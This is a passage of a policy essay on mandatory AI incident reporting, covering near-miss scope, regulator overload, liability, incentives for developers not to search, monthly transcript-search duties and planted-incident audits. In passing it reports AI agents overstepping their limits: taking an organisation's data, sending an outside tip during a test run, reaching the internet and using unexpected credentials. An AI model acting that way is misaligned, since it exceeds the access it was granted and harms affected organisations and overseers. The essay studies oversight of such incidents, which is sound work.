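Researchers disagree mostly about scope. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would make reporting compulsory, but only after deployment. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents, and Hoefer reports that the think tank GovAI wants reporting rules to include them too. A proponent of a federal database, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains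 Support*, would require reports of events such as deaths and infrastructure disruption but keep near-miss reports voluntary. Voluntary near-miss reporting works in aviation because so many people can choose to file a report. There are only a handful of AI developers, so if one company refused, a large share of near misses could go unreported.

Other governments are at an earlier stage. After the Medicare case, Australia accepted a review's recommendation to consider mandatory incident notification, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*. In October, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a voluntary international pilot scheme for reporting AI incidents, modelled on aviation. CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot* reports that he wanted participating countries to first agree on common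 categories.

### Overload, secrets and lawsuits

Under a scheme with levels, most of the tens of thousands of episodes that developers are said to be examining would appear only in quarterly counts, so a regulator would receive far fewer individual reports. The fear that reports would swamp the regulator comes from the total number of episodes. TechRadar's contributor counts roughly 30 cases that four developers disclosed between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party, and estimates that the true total is over 80. A small office could manage even several times that number. The developers' own staff are more likely to be overloaded, because they have to sort real incidents from false alarms before they can report anything.

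Unpatched flaws and trade secrets can justify withholding technical details, but a developer can report an incident without including them. Developers should send details of how to exploit a flaw only to the maker of the affected software, because attackers would have reason to steal a government collection of them.

The objection about lawsuits is stronger. A candid report records what failed and when the company knew, and Hoefer notes that this information is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to an engineer. Companies can respond by investigating less candidly. National Law Review contributors already advise companies to run incident investigations under a lawyer's direction, where appropriate, so that the findings stay privileged. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests liability protection or regulatory credit for companies that disclose near misses.

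CIRCIA protects the report but not the underlying facts. This is a better compromise than full immunity, because an organisation whose data an agent took should still be able to sue. Under a similar rule, a plaintiff could not quote the developer's report in court but could still demand the transcripts and question the staff. Some companies would still be afraid to write frankly, but the present arrangement has the same problem and produces fewer reports.

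### Developers that do not look

A duty to report the incidents a developer discovers can discourage it from looking for them. In an invented example, searching old transcripts costs a developer $2 million and turns up 40 incidents, and fixing their causes is worth $10 million to the company. With no duty to report, the search leaves the developer $8 million better off. If the law requires a report on each incident, and each report costs $300,000 in legal fees and lost business, the 40 reports cost $12 million and the search leaves the developer $4 million worse off. The developer would then do better not to search, and the law would allow this because it covers only incidents the developer has discovered.

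It is unknown how strong this effect would be among AI developers. OpenAI and Anthropic both ran huge searches in 2026 even though they could expect bad publicity from the results, so the wish to avoid reports is not the only thing that affects how much developers spend on searching. But both searches began after an incident had already become public. A developer with no publicly known incidents is under much less pressure to search, and it will look safer than its competitors as long as it finds nothing.

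Legislators can lower the cost of reporting or raise the cost of not searching. In the example, if legal protection cut the cost of each report to $100,000, the company would again benefit from searching, by $4 million. A $5 million fine for failing to search would also work, because searching would lose the company only $4 million. The US Environmental Protection Agency has long used the first approach. A company that finds a violation through a systematic audit, reports it within 21 days and fixes it can escape the punitive part of the fine, while one that finds it by chance gets a smaller discount.

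A reporting law for AI should also require companies to search for incidents, because offering them protection in exchange for reports works only if they decide the exchange is worth it. OpenAI's September proposal comes closest to this, because it pairs incident reporting with mandatory monitoring. But monitoring covers agents only as they work, so someone also has to search old transcripts when a new kind of incident comes to light.

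A workable rule could require developers to search each month's runs by the end of the following month. Anthropic would then have had to search its April cybersecurity tests by May 31, more than seven weeks before it started searching them. It would have had to search its July runs, including the one that sent the Philadelphia tip, by August 31, four weeks before it detected the tip. Either search might have failed, but this rule would have helped more in the Philadelphia case than any reporting deadline.

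The law could also require large developers to search for a new kind of incident whenever another developer reports one. Anthropic did this voluntarily in July. Under a duty, every large developer would have had to do so within, for example, 30 days and sign a statement of what it searched and what it found, even if it found nothing. A developer that had not searched would have to admit it or lie to a government body, and either would leave it in a much worse position than staying silent. The federal practices already recommend a narrower search, in which a developer that has an incident checks whether similar agents were involved or had similar failures.

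A developer could still comply with a shallow search. To detect this, an outside evaluator could plant known incidents among the transcripts. Suppose developer A finds 16 of 20 planted incidents and reports eight real ones, while developer B finds two of 20 and reports two real ones. A's search catches about 80% of incidents, so its true total is probably around 10. B's catches about 10%, which suggests a total of around 20. B reported a quarter as many incidents as A, but the corrected figures suggest it had twice as many. With this correction, a developer could no longer improve its record by searching badly. However, the estimate for B is very rough because B found so few incidents, and the method assumes that planted incidents are about as hard to spot as real ones.

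The cost of searching transcripts is a difficulty, especially for smaller developers. A rule could allow a quick automated scan of most runs and require close reading only where agents could reach the internet, used unexpected credentials or faced a task they could not solve. Developers would also have to keep transcripts long enough to search them, because otherwise they could avoid the duty by deleting the transcripts.

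Reports from outsiders provide a further check. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. If affected organisations could report suspicious agents to the same technical body, that body could compare their reports with each developer's. It would have a clear reason to audit a developer that reported nothing for a year while three organisations complained about its agents.
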